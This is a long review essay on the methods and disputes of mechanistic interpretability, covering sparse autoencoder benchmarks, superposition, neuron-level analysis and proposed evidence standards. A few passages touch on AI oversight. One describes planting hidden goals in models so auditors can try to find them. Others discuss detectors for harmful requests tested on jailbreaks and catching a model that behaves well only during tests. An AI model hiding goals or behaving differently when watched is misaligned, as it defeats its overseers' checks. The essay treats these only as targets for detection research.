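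In May 2026 one of the suite's co-authors published an audit of it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the suite's measures, including one added since its publication. Chanin began with artificial activations that he and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had designed earlier that year. These activations mix 16,384 features in known proportions, with some features depending on others, so a tester can calculate exactly how well an SAE has recovered them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 entries each and built a perfect one by hand, whose entries exactly matched the first 4,096 features.

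The measure based on professions and gender ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 imperfect ones. When the tester deleted 500 entries instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to get worse scores, with a correlation of −0.64. A related measure, which tests whether deleting the entries for one profession leaves the others intact, had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting. On a real language model, when the tester deleted 500 entries, both measures gave SAEs worse scores as their training progressed.

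The other measures did better but were less precise than people had assumed. Chanin trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. The differences between variants could be confidently distinguished from chance on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven just measure how well an SAE rebuilds its input. On several of the other scores, a different variant won in each round of training. The most reliable measure of quality involves training small probes on an SAE's entries, and uses 113 datasets, up from five in the original version.

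This weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, though they may still be the best design. They came first on five measures, but two of those were the measures that failed, so they lead on three of the remaining six. The problem is worse for papers that claimed small improvements on the two failed measures from a single run, because those differences may have been noise.

### Why the right answers are missing

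People can label a photograph of a dog by looking at it, but they can't label the features in a network's activations that way, because every tool for finding those features is itself one of the methods being tested. There may not be a single right answer either. Lan and colleagues cite work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues suggesting that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. If that is common, a contest organiser would have no single circuit to use as the hidden answer.

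Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing their methods on systems they already understand. Mueller and colleagues trained a small network to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance, then scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's real connections above the others. Chance is 0.5 on this measure, and the best method scored 0.81. The method that replaces connections one at a time and measures each effect exactly had the best faithfulness score of any method in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the full answer. But on the known circuit it scored 0.28, much worse than chance. The team suspects this was partly because the method runs so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. Even so, anyone who had picked a method by its GPT-2 score would have picked the one that did worst on the known circuit.

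Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had run a similar check on neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know what each of the chip's 3,510 transistors does. Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time, as neuroscientists study damage to parts of the brain, and found some that only one game needed. These transistors did simple, general jobs that the game happened to depend on, but a neuroscientist might have called them, for example, the Donkey Kong transistors. Other standard analyses picked up real signals, such as the chip's clock, but none revealed how the chip processes information.

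The microprocessor example shows that a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it, so a list of necessary parts is not yet an explanation. This applies quite directly to interpretability, where switching off a network's components is one of the main ways to find a circuit. But interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every activation, repeat any experiment exactly, and check an explanation on as many new inputs as they like.

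Planted behaviours are another substitute for ground truth. Researchers train a model to do something unusual, such as pursue a hidden goal, and see whether other people can find it. As in CASP, the answer is known independently of the methods being tested, and the question is closer to what alignment researchers care about. However, the researchers who planted the behaviour don't know which internal mechanism produces it, so the test can confirm that an auditor found the behaviour but not that the auditor explained it correctly.

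All these substitutes depend on artificial cases resembling natural ones. To test how much this matters, Chanin varied the design of his artificial activations in reasonable ways, and the correlation between true quality and the profession-and-gender measure ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. His case against that measure still holds because the measure also failed on a real model. But passing on one artificial system is little evidence that a method works until it passes on several.

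### Proposals for standards

Without ground truth, researchers can still agree on what counts as adequate evidence. Several groups proposed rules for this in 2025 and 2026.

The simplest proposal, which comes from statistics, is to treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. Méloux and colleagues make this proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A common analysis of the time found brain activity in response to the pictures. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small regions, and with so many tests a few will look active by chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. If someone searches 16,000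 SAE features for one that tracks deception, and accepts any result that would arise by chance one time in a thousand, about 16 features will pass even if none is related to deception.

Comparing a method's results with a random baseline is easy to do and hard to argue with. One useful baseline is a network with random weights, since a method that explains it as well as a trained network has explained nothing. The random circuits in MIB serve a similar purpose. According to Chanin, a 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and colleagues found that random features matched trained SAEs on several common measures, so the comparison can catch real problems. But it can't show which of two explanations is right when both beat chance, as the matrix and coset accounts of the S₅ networks did.

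Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, asking that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a neuron in a translation system that is active when the text mentions a male doctor. If every doctor in the training data is a man, "doctor" and "male" explain the neuron's activity equally well, and only new sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which is right. An engineer trying to remove gender bias needs to know, because a neuron that only tracks the stated gender isn't biased.

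Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on reproducibility, falsifiability and prediction, and none meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get "maybe" on the other two. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets "maybe" on the others. Concept bottleneck models, which must make decisions through concepts that people chose in advance, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Maps of a model's attention fail on all three. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results. They also leave out circuits, the field's most ambitious product. Before training small networks, Jeong and colleagues predicted which information the networks would keep, so work on circuits can meet the predictive standard at least in simple cases.

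Lan and colleagues, writing in June 2026, focus more on where the evidence goes than on the rules. Replications, failed attempts and small corrections rarely make a publishable paper. They end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find them and they may eventually disappear. The proposed platform would collect them next to the original claims and record which claims depend on which others, so readers could see what else was affected if a result failed. The community would then turn the practices that worked into guidelines.

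One precedent they give is MIAME, a 2001 list of what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. Many journals made it a condition of publication, which gave authors a strong reason to comply. The phage treaty worked without such a rule, but it bound only a handful of people who knew one another. Interpretability has too many researchers for a treaty like that, and much of its work appears on websites that no journal controls. Unless conferences or large laboratories require the platform, busy researchers will probably leave it for others to use.

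The fullest proposal is in the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. They would judge any method on five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether its importance scores match the effects of real interventions
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour it accounts for
- stability, or whether the findings survive a new random seed or a rephrased input
- causal validity, or whether the parts it names are necessary, sufficient and specific
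- human interpretability, or whether people predict or repair a model better with the explanation than without it

For most of these they give formulas. Two of the formulas for causal validity are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts) / (full performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the parts) / (full performance)

The results can be hard to interpret, as the indirect-object circuit shows. Its main name-copying heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because the model has backups for them. The whole circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87 on the original sentences but about 2.6 on sentences with two extra mentions of Mary. Barez and colleagues warn that redundant pathways make strict necessity hard to achieve and that some ratios of this kind can exceed 1.

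Reporting all five dimensions would make it harder to advertise a method by its best number, and the survey also recommends simple baselines and an account of failures. But a full evaluation would be expensive, especially the human studies, and Barez and colleagues say the thresholds for success may be arbitrary. There is also no rule for choosing between a more complete explanation and a more stable one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi found the same difficulty within simplicity alone, which could mean the number of entities an explanation assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

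The number of proposals in such a short time may overstate how far the community is converging on standards, because Fazl Barez is an author of three of them: the survey, the paper with the ratings, and the call for continuous review. Wide adoption by people who did not write the standards would be much better evidence, and the best example of this so far is the use of shared benchmarks.

### Could benchmarks fix the field on the wrong target?

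Critics of benchmarks worry that researchers will improve whatever a benchmark measures and neglect what it leaves out, as has already happened once in SAE research. For years designers competed to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer active entries, because anyone could calculate the result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could give each activation its own entry, which would rebuild every activation perfectly from a single entry but explain nothing. Matryoshka SAEs seemed good at separating concepts but scored slightly worse than their rivals on the old measure, so designers who trusted it would have passed them over.

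ImageNet is a more reassuring case. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test photographs by the original procedure. Programs that had competed on the old set for years lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their order hardly changed. The old scores were too high but were still a good guide to which programs were better. Shared measures are also easier to correct than tests devised separately for each paper, which have no common fault to find. Chanin could expose two bad measures within 14 months of SAEBench's release because so many people were using them.

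That defence does not cover a benchmark that accurately measures the wrong task. Biologists wanted the shapes of proteins, so the winning CASP entry was useful as soon as it won. Researchers study the circuit for identifying indirect objects only because they hope the same methods will later work on deception, and MIB does not test whether they will. Its tasks have short answers that a program can check, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. The published concepts in AxBench tend to be about particular words and often miss broader ideas, as Wu and colleagues concede.

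A benchmark for alignment would have to score methods on something a developer needs, such as catching a model that behaves well only during tests, and would have to include methods that never look inside the model. AxBench comes closest, because it tests steering, which is a practical task, and includes prompting, which scored highest.

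## How has the field handled results that do not fit?

In AxBench, prompting steered models far better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did. A result like that may come from a poor tool, a poor test or a mistaken theory behind the tool, and researchers rarely know which at first. Kuhn observed that they usually keep the theory. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought this was often reasonable, but he wanted a way to tell a good defence of a theory from a bad one. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he allowed researchers to protect a theory's central ideas by changing the assumptions around them. He called such a change progressive if it predicted something new and at least some of the prediction came true. If the changes only explained away awkward results, he called the research programme degenerating.

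The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to explain why a known one strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws, and only telescope observations could show which proposal was right. The first was meant to explain the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier calculated the unseen planet's position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of it. The second planet, Vulcan, was supposed to lie close to the Sun and explain the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

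Interpretability researchers have made a similar series of repairs. They proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons and then used SAEs to separate the superposed features. The SAEs produced new anomalies, and in the autumn of 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons.

### From mixed neurons to superposition

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A second example in the same network suggested superposition more strongly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata recalls finding it with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it.

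*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation of it. The inputs that activate a neuron might instead share a property nobody has noticed, or the network might have learned badly. So researchers needed separate evidence that networks overlap their features.

In 2022 a team at Anthropic produced some with a tiny network. It had to squeeze the strengths of five features into two numbers and then rebuild all five:

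h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the five strengths, h the two numbers and x′ the rebuilt strengths. W is a grid of learned weights, b is a set of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

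The pentagon works because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 therefore causes a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 on the other two features. ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the positive ones. The offset also cuts the true reading to 0.69, but the network can compensate by lengthening its vectors. As with three features on two neurons, errors arise mainly when features occur together.

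This was a promising repair by Lakatos's test because it predicted something new. If real models use superposition, they should contain clean features that no single neuron shows, and a tool that looks for sparse descriptions should find them. In 2023 Anthropic researchers tested this prediction on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE with about 4,000 entries separated the model's activations into features such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 by how well a single hypothesis explained what activated them. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

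The prediction had come true, and much of the field turned to SAEs. But the tiny network showed only that superposition can happen, and the ratings measured how easily a person could understand the features, not whether the model computes with them.

### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

The first anomaly was feature splitting. In the one-layer model, an SAE with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for data that encoded ordinary text. Anthropic's researchers saw the same splitting in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. An SAE with 1 million entries had one feature for San Francisco, an SAE with 4 million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven.

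Splitting isn't necessarily a fault, since a city has many aspects and a larger SAE has room to list them separately. But the superposition hypothesis, as most people understood it, implied that a network uses a definite set of features, and splitting leaves researchers with no SAE size at which to stop looking. The largest SAE was also incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

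Absorption is a more serious problem. David Chanin, who later audited SAEBench, and several colleagues found it in 2024 by studying spelling, where the right answers are known. One SAE entry seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". The model's activations still contained the information, but a separate entry for "short" had absorbed it.

The penalty that makes SAEs sparse encourages this. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the letter and one for the word, each of strength 1. If an SAE uses a separate entry for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it instead learns one entry that points halfway between them, with a strength of √2, the penalty is only about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the second, and the "starts with S" entry gains an exception for "short"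 that is missing from its label. Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of SAEs and found that changing their size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem. An entry for deception could presumably have exceptions too, and someone who relied on it would get no warning.

Researchers responded to absorption with new SAE designs. The Matryoshka SAE trains its first few entries to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so the entries for broad concepts have to cover their exceptions too. This reduces absorption, but its designers built it partly for that purpose, so the success is closer to fixing a fault than to a new prediction in Lakatos's sense.

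The next anomaly was that an SAE's features depend partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. In January 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained and compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. An older design was more stable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a full list of what the model uses. This advice is sensible, but it is a retreat from claiming to have found the model's own features, because calling features useful rules out much less.

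The strongest challenge to the evidence from readability came from untrained networks. Also in January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to almost 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model tried to explain the features and predict when they would be active. It did about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones. Méloux and colleagues count this result, and similar artefacts from probes and other methods, among interpretability's "dead salmon" results.

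A likely reason is that text itself has structure, some of which survives passing through a random network. An entry that responds to a single common word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also found signs that trained networks had more abstract features. So SAEs may well find real features in trained models, but a high readability score isn't enough to establish that they do.

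SAEs also lose a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that when the SAE's version of the activations replaces the original ones, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI researchers had reported a loss equivalent to about a tenfold cut in compute for an SAE on GPT-4. Bushnaq argued that most papers hid the damage by reporting the change in prediction error on a linear scale, which makes a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 look the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. Nanda broadly accepted the point but replied that converting errors into compute is difficult because it is hard to find the right curve for each model.

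### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

None of these problems would matter much to an alignment researcher if SAEs did a practical job better than the alternatives. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team trained detectors on one set of requests and tested them on new requests of the same kind, then on a different set that included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

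They had a specific reason to expect SAEs to do well on the second set. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, such as a phrase that happens to be common in the harmful examples. A detector limited to a few SAE features should have fewer accidental patterns to use. If the features are the model's real concepts, the detector should therefore work better on unfamiliar requests, which was a prediction in Lakatos's sense and could fail.

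The SAE detectors failed to match the baseline, a simple linear probe on the activations that was nearly perfect both on requests similar to the training examples and on unfamiliar ones. A detector using the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar requests, but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team then trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the activations reconstructed by the SAE also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the SAE was probably discarding information about harm.

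Smith and colleagues announced that they would give SAE research lower priority. Other researchers replied that the test was unfair because the main appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, while this test used a known concept with labelled examples. The reply has some merit, but it narrows the original claim, since many people had hoped that SAEs would work well for both known and unknown concepts. Work on SAEs has continued, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them as a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

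### The return to neurons

While others were trying to fix SAEs, Cammarata re-examined the car circuit in InceptionV1, and he now thinks that he and Olah were wrong to read it as superposition. Superposition requires a later layer to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, and he found that no later layer does. He knows of no published circuit with the structure that superposition requires. Researchers at Anthropic had already distinguished superposition from composition, in which a network represents something by combining meaningful parts. Cammarata believes that the car circuit was composition and ordinary generalisation.

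He has a similar explanation for the cat and car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, he found that the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. This is easy to check by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither.

He calls his general alternative to superposition recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

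Under superposition, a network that is short of neurons should combine more unrelated things in each neuron, whereas if Cammarata is right, each neuron should cover a broader but still coherent concept. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that the small ones had a neuron for many kinds of car where the large ones had neurons for specific cars. In the last layer, where researchers had originally found almost no readable neurons, the new architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. This is his best evidence, but it comes from a network that sorts pictures into categories. A language model has to store far more rare facts, so the pressure to overlap them may be greater.

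For language models, Cammarata gives rougher figures. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand about 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that the numbers depend on the choice of thresholds. A neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter judge might count as extra jobs.

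By contrast, in 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the definition of a job have all changed since then, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provided the first detailed measurements in November. The team, which includes Cammarata, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word fragment to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. At each layer, they set the least active 92.2 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word fragment, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

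So most of the work is done by strong activations, and these turn out to be the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by their role in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
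- The team switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation that followed the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired, at least where the neuron was strongly active.
- The descriptions were good enough to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

The last result is especially good evidence, because a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to beat them all. The first is weaker than it sounds, because random text is usually about something else, and predicting a neuron's response to near misses is much harder.

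*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a group at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, had not mentioned the name.

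Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This bears on superposition because an active neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the model's running list of numbers. If that vector held pieces of several unrelated features, the neuron would add all of them every time, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted ones. The result suggests that neurons rarely add unrelated features together. The study might still have missed a feature that the network spreads very thinly, since each neuron would add too little of it to notice.

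### What the critics say

Some of the criticism is about novelty. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did about as well as a human expert's on automated tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and used them to trace circuits. Both groups worked with the research laboratory Transluce. If anything, this earlier work makes the finding more believable, because at least three organisations have found neurons more useful than the field expected. It does make the excitement over Cammarata's essay less justified. One enthusiast quoted by MIT Technology Review called the essay a major moment in scientific history.

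Other critics doubt that the finding changes much, and *Media Monitor* reports replies from three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall prospects for interpretability.

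Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published their measurements. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and someone could describe each one accurately without knowing how they combine to produce a single answer. Cammarata concedes that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

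inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the claim about sparsity on more models. The authors pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is always switched on, out of the cut. When they counted it, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. If they ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12 per cent to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

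They then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many for each word fragment.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per word fragment | Increase |
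|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

An investigator explaining one word fragment from the largest Gemma model would therefore have 286,000 neurons to consider. Many will matter very little, and agents can read descriptions far faster than people. Still, a network can be clean in Cammarata's sense and too large for anyone to follow. The 2.9 per cent limit may also be looser than it looks because, as Bushnaq said of SAEs, the last small reductions in loss usually take the most training compute.

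Researchers also dispute what the neuron results imply about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that the neurons probably don't use it, partly because the interference would cause too much noise. But Linsefors expects something like it in the running list of numbers, which needs much more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 459,000 neurons write to a list of only 4,096 numbers for each word fragment, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. Both sides could be partly right. Neurons might be readable as they are, while a researcher who starts from the running list still needs an SAE or something similar to separate its contents.

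A result from November 2026 is awkward for both sides. SAEs and most steering methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that a longer vector in that direction means more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector whose length alone determines which of four tasks a language model does. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but produce an unrelated one when added together. A network can therefore respond very differently to different amounts of the same vector. Since a neuron contributes a varying amount of a fixed vector, a neuron that seems to have one job could in principle have several, at different strengths. Hewitt searched for these vectors on purpose, so they don't prove that models use such vectors in ordinary operation. Hewitt accepts that probes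 and steering often work well, and recommends judging any method by strong tests of what it achieves.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares the Goodfire findings with the field's original aims, one of which was to anticipate dangerous behaviour before it occurs. A description based on ordinary text may not cover what a neuron does in a situation that nobody has sampled. It is also unclear whether the methods work on leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. And when Shone and Dunlap tried neurons as detectors of harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is much the same result that Smith and colleagues had got with SAEs.

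### Self-correction or unsettled foundations?

All this is arguably healthy. Cammarata now rejects the circuit he helped discover, much as Keith Runcorn gave up his own explanation of the magnetic record in rocks. Chanin audited a benchmark he had helped write, and DeepMind's team published a result that went against two years of its own work. Phrenologists did not challenge their own work in this way. The corrections were also fast by historical standards. About 18 months passed between the first large SAEs and the main results against them, whereas chemists took decades to sort out their atomic weights.

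A less charitable observer would say that researchers have changed their minds twice in six years about what to study. They began with neurons, moved to SAE features, and are now being urged to return to neurons. Lee Sharkey was already describing the SAE programme as in crisis in 2025. The original case for superposition in real networks depended heavily on one circuit, which apparently nobody re-examined closely until one of its discoverers did. Meanwhile, researchers used SAE features to build benchmarks, automated tools and explanations of commercial models. If those features are partly products of the random seed and the sparsity penalty, some of that work will have to be redone.

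By Lakatos's test, the field's record is mixed. Superposition was progressive at first, because it led researchers to look for features that they then seemed to find. The later repairs to SAEs mostly protected the idea. Researchers interpreted splitting as a hierarchy, responded to instability by claiming less, and used SAEs for something else after they failed on harmful requests. Researchers also made a risky prediction about unfamiliar requests, but it was wrong.

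The return to neurons has produced new predictions that came true, such as the coherent neurons in small networks and the passages that activated neurons more than any known text. But its defenders have their own ways of avoiding refutation. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, they can look for a shared shape, a shared history during training or a shared output, and with enough places to look, they will usually find something. The shared output is convincing for the John neuron because anyone can check that the word is the same. It is less clear what would count as a failure for a neuron whose functions are only loosely related. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which at least allows for failures.

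The neuron programme also relies on readable descriptions, which proved to be unreliable evidence for SAEs when Heap and colleagues tried networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline and used simulations to test a neuron's effect on the model as well as its readability. These are improvements, but it would be prudent to run the same tests on a network with random weights before relying on the descriptions.

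Money may also affect how quickly the question is settled. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. That gives Goodfire a commercial reason to present neurons favourably and other laboratories a reason to check its claims.

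On balance, the evidence shows that language-model neurons are more readable than most of the field believed in 2023. It doesn't show that superposition is absent from the rest of the network, or settle whether a complete explanation can be written in terms of neurons. That uncertainty matters little for detecting a behaviour, since DeepMind's simple probe did not depend on any theory of features, but it matters a great deal for certifying that a model is safe. The group behind inneratom-ai is planning a labelling study of Cammarata's 90 per cent, which may be the next direct test. The study will be most informative if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as one job.

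## Which rival schools remain, and are they converging?

The researchers who disagree about neurons and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also disagree about whether their field has a paradigm yet. In Kuhn's account, a field has fewer rival schools once it acquires its first paradigm. Many researchers call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", which would make rival schools normal. Sharkey (2025) disputes this label in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*.

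### A borrowed paradigm

Lee Sharkey of Goodfire holds that interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it took from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Connectionism is an older tradition that models the mind with networks of simple units. It already included the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap in the same neurons.

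The methods are also old. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel learned what neurons in a cat's visual system do by finding the patterns that excited them most. Interpretability researchers similarly collect the texts or images that most strongly activate an artificial neuron to learn what it does. Neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain to see what stops working, much as interpretability researchers switch off attention heads. Even the prized results in the two fields look alike. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported one that responded to Donald Trump in 2021.

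Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes two smaller ones, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some machine-learning researchers doubted that networks contained any interpretable structure, so a paper could contribute just by finding some. That wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons, although neuroscientists had known about similar neurons for years. The second wave began in 2022, with superposition as its explanation for polysemantic neurons and SAEs as its main tool. Sharkey thinks it entered a crisis in early 2025, when Google DeepMind's poor results on harmful requests added to the problems of feature splitting and absorption. More basically, nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Some features seemed to need several dimensions, and there was no general way to tell where one feature ended and the next began.

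Sharkey concedes that this depends on how one classifies the field. Someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic, because its researchers are still fighting for recognition within machine learning and have not yet agreed on facts, concepts and practices.

Two commenters on the post question how much the label matters. TsviBT asks what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Adam Shai, an interpretability researcher, suspects that most people who say "pre-paradigmatic" already mean that the field lacks a good paradigm. Daniel Tan had made that complaint in the title of a 2024 post, *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. Sharkey agrees that the question may have little bearing on what researchers should do.

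Kuhn later held that even early schools have paradigms of a sort, which largely resolves this dispute. Sharkey's list of borrowings is good evidence for a paradigm in that weak sense, while TsviBT is asking for one that helps people solve the important puzzles.

The more important disagreement is over the quality of what interpretability inherited. Molecular biology also drew on older fields, but those were mature and had standards that worked. Sharkey admits that computational neuroscience has made limited progress, and blames the difficulty of experimenting on brains. Shai points out that artificial networks remove this difficulty, yet the same approach has made little progress on them, which is weak evidence that the approach is at fault. Sharkey replies that we can't infer from slow progress how far from current ideas to look, and that the next paradigm could easily be close to them.

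The division into waves is loose. If each popular method counts as a small paradigm, almost any field's history will contain a few, and Sharkey describes the argument as vague and partly subjective. He also had an interest in declaring a crisis, since his team was developing a candidate for the third wave.

### Two communities with similar methods

An older division in the field was mainly social. Researchers in natural language processing were looking inside language models long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was used. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue the grammatical information in models' activations. They also argued over whether a model's attention map explains its decisions, and became wary of overinterpreting such evidence.

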